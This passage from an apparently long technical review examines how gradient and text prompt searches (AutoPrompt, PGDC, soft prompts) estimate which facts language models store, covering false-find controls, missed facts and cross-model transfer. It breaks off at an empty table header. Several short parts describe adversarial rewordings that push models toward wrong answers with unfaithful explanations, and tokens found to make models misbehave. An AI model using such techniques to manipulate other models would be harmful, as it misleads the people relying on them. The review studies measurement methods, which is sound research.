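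The test is also slow, since finding one minimal prompt can take from a few minutes to about ten hours. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes a faster substitute that looks for sparse soft prompts, in which most of the numbers are zero. Given what Chen and colleagues found, any measure based on soft prompts needs a control on text outside the training data.

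### Comparing the true answer with matched false ones

Another possible solution is to compare how much searching each answer requires. If the model stores Dante's birthplace, a search for a prompt that produces "Florence" might succeed sooner, or with fewer tokens, than the same search for "Naples". The evidence would then be the difference between the two searches, so it wouldn't matter that a prompt for "Naples" also exists.

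Suppose a researcher runs the same search for Florence and for 19 other Italian cities, and records how many updates each one takes. If nothing in the model favors Florence, each city has the same chance of being the easiest, so Florence will come first 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 such facts, the true answer should come first about 50 times by chance. If it came first 400 times, and always did so for stored facts, the share of stored facts would be:

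*s* = (0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 37 percent

This would estimate a total, but it would not identify which 37 percent the model stores.

The false answers are difficult to choose. They should be of the same type as the true one, have the same number of tokens and be about equally common. Restricting them to Italian cities also removes the clue in an Italian name, but other clues may remain. Matching the answers on the probability the model gives them before the search would remove some of the evidence the test is meant to detect, because a high initial probability can itself result from storing the fact. Repeating the comparison with invented people, each assigned a birthplace at random, would show whether the procedure favors the designated answer even when there is no fact to store.

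Several experiments come close to this comparison, but none measures search effort for true answers against matched false ones. Yin and colleagues ran AutoPrompt only on false facts. Bhargava and colleagues got the model to produce the true next token more often than the 75 most likely tokens, but the true token was probably more likely to begin with. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared true and false answers to questions about Harry Potter, but they measured the answers' probabilities without running a search. Llama 2 Chat gave clearly higher probabilities to the true answers, even after other researchers had tried to make it unlearn the books. Comparing probabilities may therefore provide some of the same evidence as comparing search effort.

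Chen and colleagues measured effort, but compared different models on the same text. Their result is discouraging for soft prompts, since training a model on the invented authors did not make answers about them easier to bring out. Token prompts look more promising. The shortest prompt that produced a famous quote was often shorter than the quote, which never happened with unfamiliar news sentences, so the prompt length needed seems to depend on what the model has memorized. It is unknown whether the same holds for an answer of one or two tokens.

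A search that reaches every answer almost at once, as Chen and colleagues' longer searches did, won't distinguish true answers from false ones. A weaker search, limited to real tokens and a few updates, would be more likely to show any difference.

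## Does forcing the prompt to keep its meaning solve the problem?

AutoPrompt can make a model name Adobe as the creator of IBM Connections because its search doesn't require the prompt to remain a fair question. Yin and colleagues, who ran that test, designed a search that adds this requirement, called projected gradient descent with constraints (PGDC). PGDC starts from an ordinary question, changes it to make the correct answer more probable, and penalizes changes that seem to alter its meaning. In their summary, they say the method reveals "what models truly know", as opposed to what a model produces only under a lucky wording.

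They set four requirements for a search of this kind:

- Universality: it works on most current models, whatever their size or design.
- Truthfulness: the prompt keeps the meaning of the original question, including its subject and relation.
- Robustness: it tends not to find prompts for facts that the model cannot answer.
- Optimality: it finds as many as possible of the facts that only some wordings bring out.

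Robustness and optimality are hard to achieve together because a more intensive search usually finds more false facts as well as more stored ones. PGDC relies on truthfulness to keep the false ones out.

### One round of the search

PGDC is a cross between a search for tokens and a search for vectors. It turns the question into vectors and moves them freely, but replaces a vector with a real token whenever the two are close enough. The search tries to lower this quantity:

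total loss = answer loss + λ₁ × distance in meaning + λ₂ × distance from real tokens

The answer loss is −log P(answer), measured at the position in the model's output where the answer is most probable. This lets the answer come anywhere, so "the city of Florence" is as good as "Florence".

To measure the distance in meaning, the program adds an end-of-text marker to the original question and to the current prompt, runs the tested model on both, and takes the straight-line distance between the two vectors from the model's last layer. To measure the distance from real tokens, it calculates how far each position in the prompt is from the nearest token's embedding and adds up these distances.

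Suppose the question is "Dante hails from …", each word is one token, and the model gives "Florence" a probability of 5 percent. The answer loss is 3.00, and both distances are zero because nothing has changed yet. A gradient step then moves all three vectors, which raises the probability to 10 percent and produces a distance in meaning of 0.8. Next, the program compares each vector's distance from its nearest token with a threshold *c*, here 0.3:

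| Original token | Nearest token after the step | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dante" | "Dante" | 0.1 | returns to "Dante" |
| "hails" | "comes" | 0.2 | becomes "comes" |
| "from" | "from" | 0.6 | stays a free vector |

Suppose λ₁ is 0.5 (a made-up value) and λ₂ is 0.01 (the published one). After the step and before the replacements, the total loss is 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 2.71. This is lower than 3.00, so the step counts as an improvement even though the meaning has shifted. The next round starts from "Dante comes" and a free vector. PGDC runs for up to 25 rounds, and with LLaMA 2 it found the best prompt for most questions within 15.

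As the example shows, the meaning term penalizes a change in meaning but doesn't prevent it, because a large enough rise in the answer's probability can outweigh the penalty. How large depends on λ₁, but the published list of settings includes neither λ₁ nor *c*. The search also updates every position, including the subject's name, so only the penalty keeps Dante in the question.

The published pseudocode also stops after the last round without turning the remaining free vectors into tokens. If Yin and colleagues scored prompts in that state, some of those prompts could have carried information that no reader can see. The prompts they print consist entirely of tokens, so they may have added a final conversion.

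### More true facts, few extra false ones

Yin and colleagues tested PGDC on ParaRel's facts with four models, the newest of them from 2023. They compared it with two simpler methods, both scored by the existential standard. One uses the paraphrases alone, and the other puts four worked examples about similar facts before them. The table shows the percentage of facts for which each method produced the target answer. The last column covers COUNTERFACT, whose target answers are false.

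| Model | Any paraphrase | Any paraphrase, with examples | PGDC | PGDC, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 47.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-J | 40.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA 2 | 54.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 3.4 |
| Vicuna | 55.0 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 3.5 |

PGDC runs a separate search from each paraphrase, and only one has to succeed, so the first column is the right baseline for measuring what the search adds, which is about 15 to 30 percentage points. On the three larger models, worked examples achieve most of that gain without gradients and without using the answer to the question. PGDC scores 4 points higher than worked examples on LLaMA 2 and no higher on Vicuna.

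The false facts provide the best evidence for PGDC. Compared with plain paraphrases, PGDC raised the share of false answers by at most about one point and the share of true answers by at least 15. AutoPrompt produced the same false answers 33 to 92 percent of the time. PGDC also scored zero on questions about invented organisms, whose answers no model could have stored.

The worked examples did worse on the false facts, with up to 9.3 percent for LLaMA 2, but the comparison is biased against them because the examples in this test were also false. One named IBM as the creator of Windows Embedded CE, for instance, so the model had a pattern of false answers to continue.

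These controls also help judge other methods. When Yin and colleagues showed LLaMA 2 complete statements and asked whether they were true, it accepted 44.2 percent of the true facts under at least one wording, but also 36.5 percent of the false ones. The first number alone is therefore not a good estimate of what the model stores.

Some results suggest that PGDC's score depends on how well the search works on a model, as AutoPrompt's does. On KAssess, a larger set of facts covering 600 relations, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna scored about the same when prompted with plain paraphrases (50.0 and 51.2 percent), but PGDC raised LLaMA 2 to 69.8 percent and Vicuna only to 57.6 percent. LLaMA 2 may store more facts that are hard to elicit, or the search may just work better on it.

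PGDC also produced an odd result on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that Yin and colleagues rewrote without the answer options. On the questions about human aging, it gave GPT-2 a score of 29.3 percent, while the four larger and newer models scored between 3.9 and 9.8 percent. Even if the figure is not a misprint, GPT-2 is unlikely to store three times as many of these facts as any of the others.

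### Did the prompts keep their meaning?

Yin and colleagues took 200 random samples from ParaRel and asked three college students whether PGDC's prompt meant the same as the original question. The students judged that it did for 80.5 percent of the prompts for GPT-2, 83.3 percent for LLaMA 2, 85.1 percent for GPT-J and 86.2 percent for Vicuna. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.64, which at these proportions means that any two students gave the same verdict about 90 percent of the time.

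So between one in seven and one in five prompts had changed their meaning. That may sound tolerable, but the search also changed the result for only a minority of the facts:

| Model | Gain over plain paraphrases (points) | Prompts with a changed meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| LLaMA 2 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna | 14.7 | 13.8 |

For three of the four models, the two columns are almost equal. This is probably a coincidence, and a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. But if the sample is representative of all the prompts, there were enough faulty ones to account for nearly the whole gain. To tell whether they did, we would need to know how often the meaning changed among the prompts that turned a wrong answer into a right one, which Yin and colleagues don't report.

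The students' instructions were also lenient. The students had to decide whether both texts could be used to ask for the same piece of knowledge, and they could ignore bad grammar and harmless gibberish. They were not told to look for hints, although a prompt can ask for the right fact and still give away part of the answer.

One of the paper's examples of a successful prompt has this problem. The original question was "Isatis tinctoria is a source of …", with the answer indigo. PGDC's version, "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye …", adds the hint "natural dye". A model that stored nothing about this plant could still guess indigo, since it is among the best-known natural dyes. Putting an invented plant's name into the same prompt would show how much the hint contributes.

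This example can be read more favorably if the model itself generated "the natural dye". The hint would then have come from the model too, and the example would be decent evidence that the model stores the fact. This is plausible because the published procedure moves vectors but has no step that adds positions, and "Isatis tinctoria, a source of" is about as long as the original. Yin and colleagues also present the example as a case in which the model generates some words of its own before the answer. However, they print "the natural dye" as part of the prompt, and they mention that a prompt's length can vary between rounds.

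In an example that is harder to defend, PGDC changed "The associated item of source code is …" to "The early item of source code is a simple …", for which the answer is "program". Yin and colleagues call this an optimal paraphrase, but "early" does not mean "associated".

### The tested model measures its own distance in meaning

PGDC's penalty allows changes like these because it measures meaning only roughly. It compares vectors from the tested model, which learned to predict the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that this kind of training shapes a model's last-layer vectors to distinguish between possible next tokens, not to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

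Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, tested the vector at the end-of-text marker directly. They took 500 excerpts from two books and replaced one, two or three words in each, either with synonyms or with random words. In one excerpt, "good relations" became "right relations" in the synonym version and "than relations" in the random version. A good measure would rate the synonym versions as clearly more similar to the originals, but the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. The excerpts averaged 46 words, so one word may matter less in them than in a short question. The test also used the angle between vectors, whereas PGDC uses the distance between them. Even so, the kind of vector that PGDC depends on did poorly in this test.

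The measure is also flawed because weak models give the least reliable answers and judgments of meaning. GPT-2 gained the most from PGDC and also had the most prompts whose meaning changed.

A better measure would still have to distinguish similar meanings from equal ones. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, give the example of "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" and the same question with 3*p*. The two are very similar, but they have different answers. Liang and colleagues therefore use a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check each new wording against five conditions:

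- the original and the new wording imply each other;
- the new wording adds no information;
- it leaves out nothing essential;
- it keeps the meaning;
- it has the same correct answer.

The condition against added information would exclude "the natural dye" if that phrase was part of the prompt. But when two people reviewed a sample of the checker's results, one rejected 23 percent of the wordings it had accepted and the other rejected 32 percent.

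Yin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They list as a limitation that the meaning may change with "a small probability", especially for weaker models such as GPT-2, although their own raters found a change in 14 to 20 percent of prompts. The other limitation they give is that PGDC looks only for facts that no wording can get the model to state. It does not distinguish facts that need one special wording from facts that work with any wording, which they leave to future work.

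### Why the false facts were easy to reject

The way the false facts were chosen may explain why PGDC produced only 3 to 5 percent of the false answers, even though so many prompts changed their meaning. The facts come from COUNTERFACT, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test methods for changing the facts a model stores. They wanted difficult cases, so they picked false objects that start with low scores compared with the true ones. Before any editing, GPT-J gave the true object a higher probability than the false one in about 84 percent of cases.

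So a prompt usually has to shift the probabilities further to produce a false answer, which must overtake a true one the model already ranks higher, than to produce a true answer the model hasn't learned. Suppose a model gives the true creator of a program a probability of 60 percent and a false one 0.1 percent. To reverse their order, a prompt has to change the ratio between them by a factor of more than 600. Now suppose the model has never encountered a certain composer, and gives Rome a probability of 20 percent as the birthplace and Florence, the correct answer, 5 percent. A factor of just over 4 is then enough. A penalty that permits only small changes to the question could easily block the first prompt and allow the second, and PGDC would then wrongly indicate that the model stores the composer's birthplace.

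Questions about the invented organisms have no stored rival answer, but their answers can be almost impossible to guess. In *ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023), a program creates each organism from a real one in an online encyclopedia. It keeps some of the real organism's properties, drops others, and adds more from its relatives. It alters numbers by adding random noise. A name such as "Alcuna" combines pieces of "alpaca" and "vicuna".

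One question in the PGDC experiment asks for the body length of the "Leuciaiaivea", with an expected answer of 8.1 cm. A prompt would have to make several particular tokens probable in the right order, and a hint as mild as "natural dye" could not do that. Plain questions also scored zero with all four models, so the search had no near misses to exploit. Each question about the invented organisms also has only one wording, so PGDC had fewer starting points than it did on the real facts. PGDC's score of zero would mean very little if AutoPrompt also scored zero on these questions, but Yin and colleagues compared the two methods only on COUNTERFACT.

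### Facts from after the end of training

A better control would use facts that are true, plausible and too recent for the model to have stored, such as the winner of a football final played after the training data ends. The model may produce a reasonable guess, but it has no stored answer that could interfere.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of this kind for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. It has 744 questions about events after March 25, 2025. They used it for multiple-choice tests, not prompt search, but their results show how often a model can guess correctly. The smallest OLMo 2 model they tested chose the right answer about 33 percent of the time and the largest about 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for random choices among four options.

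Those figures come from a filtered version of the questions. Ye and colleagues first asked three OLMo 2 models each question without the answer options, 11 times per model, and dropped every question that any model got right even once. They did this, sensibly, to remove facts that the models might know from earlier events. The filtered set would be a bad control for prompt search, however, because the dropped questions include the ones that are easiest to guess, where a search is most likely to produce a false find. Ye and colleagues also keep an unfiltered version, which would be a better control.

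Even a model with no relevant training can score above chance for reasons that are hard to foresee. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model never trained on Persian text scored 26.0 percent on difficult multiple-choice questions in Persian and 31.4 percent on easier ones, where chance was 20 percent. The researchers used these scores instead of chance as their baseline. A control for PGDC would likewise need to measure the false-find rate separately for each model and each kind of question.

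The estimate of how many facts the model stores depends heavily on how often the search produces facts that the model doesn't store. PGDC brought out 71.4 percent of ParaRel's facts with LLaMA 2. If the search always brings out stored facts and produces 3.4 percent of the others, as it did for the false facts, the model stores about 70 percent of ParaRel's facts. If it produces 20 percent of the others, the model stores about 64 percent, and if it produces 40 percent, the model stores about 52 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for plausible facts that the model never learned.

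### Equal meaning does not guarantee an equal chance for every answer

A perfect measure of meaning would rule out hints like "the natural dye", but a search could still pick the fair wording that happens to favor the target. In *SECA*, Liang and colleagues tested such a search on 347 multiple-choice questions, selected because all their models gave the correct answer the highest probability. For each question, the target was the most probable wrong option. Instead of using gradients, the program had a language model propose new wordings and kept those that passed the five conditions and made the wrong option more probable.

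The table gives the success rate, which is the percentage of questions where the model chose a wrong option and defended it with a false or unfaithful explanation in at least one of 30 answers.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 36.9 |

Some of these successes must come from wordings that the checker should have rejected. But even if a third of Qwen's did, its success rate would still be about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent for the original wording. The task is easier than an open question because the prompt already lists the wrong answer. The wrong options also start out as the model's second choice, so they are much more plausible guesses than COUNTERFACT's false objects.

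Stronger models resist this better but aren't immune. GPT-5, a model from 2025, lost 4 to 10 percent of its correct answers after one meaning-preserving paraphrase from *Hallucination-R1*, and 12 to 26 percent when the worst of five paraphrases counted. The ranges cover different tests and versions of the paraphrase generator. Even with a much stronger model than the ones Yin and colleagues tested, then, a search that must preserve meaning still has some room to change the result. The figures don't measure how often a search could make GPT-5 produce a particular answer that it doesn't store.

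### Searching for questions instead of wordings

PGDC starts with a known fact and searches for a wording. Wang and Lu's method (*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, AAAI, 2026) instead starts with a topic and searches for questions on either side of the knowledge boundary. It never tries to make a chosen answer more probable, so it can't encode that answer in the prompt. It needs the model's answer probabilities but not its gradients.

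The method uses reinforcement learning, and each round has four steps:

1. A language model, GLM-4-9B, writes a question for a smaller target model.
2. The target model answers, and the program computes the entropy of the answer, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over different tokens.
3. The program gives a reward equal to the change in entropy since the previous answer, whether up or down.
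4. It updates its estimate of which questions earn high rewards, and uses that estimate to choose the next one, with an occasional random choice.

Wang and Lu place a question inside the boundary if the entropy is 40 or less, and outside if it is 170 or more. They tested three target models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Only about 20 percent of more than 2,000 answers fell between the two cut-offs, which they take as a sign that the zone of uncertainty is narrow. The reward may have contributed to this, because it is highest for jumps between very low and very high entropy and does little to encourage questions that fall in the middle.

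The questions themselves raise a bigger doubt. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" is inside the boundary, with an entropy of 26.6. Those outside include "Are there limits to human creativity?", with 211.3, and "What challenges might future telemedicine face?", with 205.7. These two have no single correct answer, so there is no fact that a model could fail to store.

The length of the answers probably explains much of the difference. The published formula gives the entropy for one token, which can't exceed 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Values of 26 or 211 must therefore combine more than one token. If the program adds up the entropies of all the tokens, a long essay on creativity will get a high score even if the entropy of each token is fairly low.

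Entropy did help separate answerable from unanswerable questions on three datasets written by people. Averaged over the two kinds of question, it was right 67 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the best of seven other methods on each dataset. But many unanswerable questions in such datasets have no known answer, so this is a different task from finding which facts a model lacks. The method also measures confidence without checking the answer, so it would place the question of Dante's birthplace inside the boundary even if the model confidently answered Rome.

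## When does prompt search miss facts that a model stores?

When a prompt search fails, the model may lack the fact, or the search may have stopped before it reached a prompt that works. Unlike a successful search, a failed one doesn't produce a working prompt that other people can read and test with false answers.

Yin and colleagues define a fact as unanswerable if its answer stays below a probability cut-off under every possible wording. No program can try every wording, and theirs, PGDC, stops after 25 rounds, so some facts it labels unanswerable could turn out to be answerable with more rounds. A few more would probably add little, since PGDC usually found its best prompt well before the last round, but other starting points or another method might find more. On the KAssess facts, Yin and colleagues report that the facts PGDC found with LLaMA 2 "almost cover" those found by simpler methods,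 which means that ordinary prompts brought out some facts that PGDC missed.

### Searches that fail when a good prompt exists

Researchers can test a search method on a problem whose solution they already know. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) tested whether search methods could recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the internal activations those prompts produced in the smallest GPT-2. PEZ, which moves free vectors and replaces them with nearby tokens, recovered none of the prompts in an average of 102 minutes. Trying tokens in random order recovered all of them in about 65 minutes. A third method, which used gradients only to decide which tokens to try first, recovered all of them in 28 seconds.

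The two successful methods could confirm each token before moving on to the next, because GPT-2's activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that point. A search for a fact can't check tokens one at a time, because the answer's probability depends on the whole prompt. But many different prompts may bring out a fact, while this test accepted only one. PEZ's failure rate on this test therefore can't be applied to facts, but it does show that a gradient search can run for a long time and find nothing when a solution exists.

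The best evidence about stored facts comes from LAMA's two one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of". Their training facts contain almost no patterns for a prompt to exploit, so a high score has to come mainly from the model's recall. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Zhong and colleagues report for the smaller BERT.

| Prompt | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Handwritten | 68.0 |
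| LPAQA | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt, five vectors | 49.6 |
| OptiPrompt, ten vectors | 60.7 |
| OptiPrompt, starting from the handwritten template | 59.6 |

On "capital of", the prompts rank in almost the reverse of their order on LAMA as a whole, where OptiPrompt did best. BERT answered about 172 of 233 facts correctly with the handwritten template and about 131 with AutoPrompt's prompt. AutoPrompt therefore missed at least 41 facts that BERT answers correctly when given a plain English sentence.

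Zhong and colleagues suggest that very few prompts work well for capitals, and that the search has trouble finding them. This can't fully explain the last row of the table, because that search started from the template that scores 68 percent and ended with a worse prompt. It may have taken steps that were too large or overfitted its 800 training facts. It also minimizes a loss rather than the number of wrong answers.

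### Why the searches fail

The loss for a prompt is non-convex and can have many local minima, so the result depends on where the search starts and on chance. *ADAPT* measured this by using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, AutoPrompt's successor, to search for texts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, such as one that responds to text about Marvel films. The activations reached in repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20 percent of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from a model-written prompt worked better than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

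The starting point had a larger effect when Melamed and colleagues searched for unreadable equivalents of 100 ordinary prompts. Starting from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens about 90 percent of the time. A single search may therefore miss facts that a search from another starting point would find.

Prompt search can also miss stored facts because it ranks replacement tokens with a linear estimate. *ADAPT* drew candidates from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and checked which ones helped. Tokens near the top of the ranking were barely more common among the helpful ones than tokens near the bottom, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The gradient also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, so a shortlist would tend to leave them out. *GlitchMiner*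 (2024), which searches for tokens that make models misbehave, proposes considering only tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is most accurate. This makes the ranking more reliable but rules out any distant token that would have worked better.

Even a perfect search can miss stored facts if it minimizes the wrong quantity. Suppose that 72 of 100 training facts about continents have Antarctica as the answer and 28 have Europe, and that the model stores all of them. Compare two prompts:

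| | Fair prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Places in Antarctica: probability of "Antarctica" | 50% | 90% |
| Places in Europe: probability of "Europe" | 50% | 30% |
| Places in Europe: probability of "Antarctica" | 20% | 60% |
| Correct answers | 100 | 72 |
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The search selects the biased prompt because it has the lower loss, even though it gets all 28 European places wrong. Something similar probably happened with Snowdon, which BERT placed in Antarctica when given the tuned prompts. Antarctica is the answer for about 72 percent of the facts for that relation. With LPAQA's paraphrased prompt, BERT correctly placed Snowdon in Europe.

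AutoPrompt's "bishop" prompt is the extreme case. BERT answers "bishop" for every subject, so the prompt can't bring out any other position, even if BERT stores it. The search still looks successful because it scored about 27 percent, compared with only 8.0 percent for the handwritten template.

Prompt search can also miss stored facts when it uses one prompt for a whole relation. The wording that gets the model to give one person's birthplace may fail for another person, so a shared prompt can't always work for both. In the LPAQA experiments, the model answered correctly for many more facts with at least one of the prompts than with the best single prompt for each relation. Some of that difference is luck, but it is large enough that a single prompt could miss many stored facts. Searching for a separate prompt for each fact avoids this problem, but the search then uses the answer as its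 target.

Finally, LAMA accepts only one-token answers. A model can't get credit for a city whose name takes two tokens, and it can't reason before answering, though reasoning helps with some facts. When researchers compare models with different vocabularies, each answer has to be a single token in all of them, so one comparison of 15 models, described below, kept 25,358 of LAMA's 34,039 facts. Requiring one exact token also produces misses that aren't failures of recall. With the handwritten template, BERT predicted "prize" for the Dally M Medal, which LAMA counted as wrong because the reference answer is "award".

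### Do prompts found on one model work on another?

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on 15 models from 2020 or earlier and tested each model's prompts on all the others. They also tested a mixed search, in which one model proposes tokens and another chooses among them. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models. In the column headings, "BERT" means the smaller version of BERT.

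| Model tested | Handwritten | Found on the same model | Found on BERT | Found on BERT and T5 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 35.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa base | 26.4 | 39.6 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| T5 large | 28.2 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.5 | 12.9 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| BART large | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 33.7 |

Prompts found by searching on BERT scored 50.1 percent on BERT itself and an average of 25.2 percent on the other 14 models. Handwritten templates averaged 21.1 percent on those 14 models, and searching each model separately gave roughly 31.5 percent. Part of the loss occurs because models split text differently. AutoPrompt sometimes joins fragments into non-words such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may divide into different tokens.

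The last two rows are further evidence of failed searches. On GPT-2 large, AutoPrompt's prompts did worse than the handwritten templates and the prompts from BERT, and much worse than the prompts from the mixed search, so AutoPrompt missed better prompts that existed. Some of the extra correct answers may be guesses, but AutoPrompt should still have found the prompts that produced them, since it looks for anything that makes the correct answers more probable. OptiPrompt scored 44.1 percent on the same model. Someone who relied on AutoPrompt alone would conclude that GPT-2 large stores about a quarter as many of these facts as BERT does, but most of that gap comes from how well the search works on each model.

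Combining models doesn't always help. Combining BERT and T5 raised the average over all 15 models from 26.9 to 29.5 percent, but combining T5 with a medium-sized GPT-2 reached only 16.0 percent, less than T5 alone.

Soft prompts hardly transfer between models. A vector has no fixed meaning outside the model it was tuned for, and many models use vectors of a different length. Among models with vectors of the same length, Rakotonirina and colleagues measured less than 5 percent accuracy whenever they moved a prompt to a different model family. Replacing BERT's tuned vectors with their nearest tokens would let other models use the prompt, but it cut accuracy on BERT itself from 48.3 to 1.2 percent.

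Later studies are more encouraging about token prompts, but they don't test recall of facts. Melamed and colleagues tuned unreadable prompts on Vicuna and gave them to other chat models, and GPT-4 graded the replies. Gemini Pro received the top grade for 75 of 100 prompts, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used gradients from two open models to turn short passages into garbled text, then asked other models questions about them. With the garbled text, average accuracy fell from 98 to 80 percent on simple questions about invented things, and from 88 to 54 percent on easy arithmetic problems. The garbled versions keep many of the original words, which makes transfer easier. When the words were only shuffled and mixed with stray symbols, accuracy was still 54 percent on the simple questions and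 27 percent on the arithmetic.

When a search rewrites prompts in ordinary language, how well those prompts work on other models varies by task. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, and occasionally did worse than the starting prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if one text implies another, and tried the prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other ten. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. On chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found 31 improvements, 16 declines and two unchanged results among 49 pairs of models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro did better with a prompt from another model than with the best prompt from its own search, much as GPT-2 large did with BERT's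 prompts.

Successful transfer would not in itself be evidence that a prompt recalls facts, because a hint could work on many models too.

### Searching a model without its parameters

A backward pass requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can't run AutoPrompt, OptiPrompt or PGDC on a closed model. They often can't see its probabilities either. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get probabilities from them. The hosted models they tested return probabilities only for the 19 most likely first tokens, so an outsider gets no value for "Florence" if it ranks twentieth. On the test where these probabilities were hardest to get, between 13.5 and 51 percent of the values they needed were missing, depending on the model.

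A text-only search can replace gradient search for proposing wordings. In Melamed and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's guesses matched the original prompts about as well as the prompts found by a gradient search that started from arbitrary tokens. The gradient search won 54 percent of the comparisons. Worked examples, which did as well as PGDC on Vicuna, also need no gradients.

Small improvements in a prompt are much harder to detect from the model's text output alone. Suppose a new wording raises the probability of "Florence" from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. A search program that can read the probability will detect the fivefold gain and build on it. A program that samples 20 answers for each wording will get no "Florence" 98 percent of the time with the old wording and 90 percent with the new one, so it will usually miss the improvement. Text-only searches are therefore likely to miss facts that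 start out with a very low probability. For the same reason, they have more trouble finding prompts that produce a chosen false answer, unless the program that writes the prompts is given that answer and adds hints.

An outsider can also search for prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one. A prompt that works and passes the controls for false finds is as good as any other evidence that the closed model stores the fact. Failure is only weak evidence that the fact is missing, because nobody has searched for a prompt that suits the closed model.

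### How a correct total can hide a wrong list

Misses lower the score and false finds raise it, so the two can cancel. Suppose a model stores six of ten facts, and a search misses two of those but produces the answers to two that the model doesn't store:

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
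| Search succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The total is correct, but the list is wrong about four facts. A developer who used the list to decide what to teach the model would teach facts 5 and 6, which the model already stores, and skip facts 7 and 8, which it doesn't.

BERT's results for musical instruments show a similar trade-off on real data. Replacing the handwritten template with AutoPrompt's prompt raised the number of correct answers from about 72 to 219 out of 949. But on the 706 hard facts, which the simple models of Zhong and colleagues could not predict from the training data, the number fell from about 53 to 6. With AutoPrompt's prompt, BERT answers "piano" for nearly everyone, so it is right about the pianists but wrong about most of the other musicians whose instruments it had identified with the handwritten template.

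The earlier formula for the measured share assumed that a search always brings out stored facts. If it misses a share *m* of them, and produces the answers to a share *f* of the facts that the model doesn't store, then:

measured share = *s* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*) × *f*

*s* = (measured share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The earlier estimate that LLaMA 2 stores about 70 percent of ParaRel's facts assumed that PGDC misses no stored facts. With the same figures, the estimate (*s*) rises to 79 percent if PGDC misses 10 percent of stored facts, and to 89 percent if it misses 20 percent.

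Yin and colleagues ran controls for *f* but not for *m*. A researcher could measure *m* by teaching a model facts about invented countries, confirming with one wording that the model stores them, and then counting how many the search misses when it starts from a different wording.

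## Can storage be measured by restoring the context in which a fact was learned?

Calderon and colleagues give the model a Wikipedia passage that was probably in its training data, cut off just before the object of a fact, and check whether the model completes it correctly. This requires neither gradients nor internal activations, so it works on closed models. It also avoids the main fault of using gradient search on a single fact, which is that the search changes the prompt to make the answer more probable.

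### How WikiProfile sorts facts

According to Wikipedia, three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile benchmark uses two tasks to test whether a model stores this fact. In the first, the model has to continue the article from the word "bassist". In the second, it gets the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The benchmark includes the second task because chat models often answer questions more reliably than they continue documents.

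Four more questions omit the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two reverse the relation by asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

The model passes a task if more than half of its eight gradable responses are correct. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage tasks, and as known if it passes all four questions. The storage tasks never allow thinking (step-by-step reasoning before the answer), because a model might use it to work out a fact it doesn't store. The researchers ask the four questions both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of WikiProfile's 2,150 facts in each profile for five of the 13 models.

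| Profile | Stored | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
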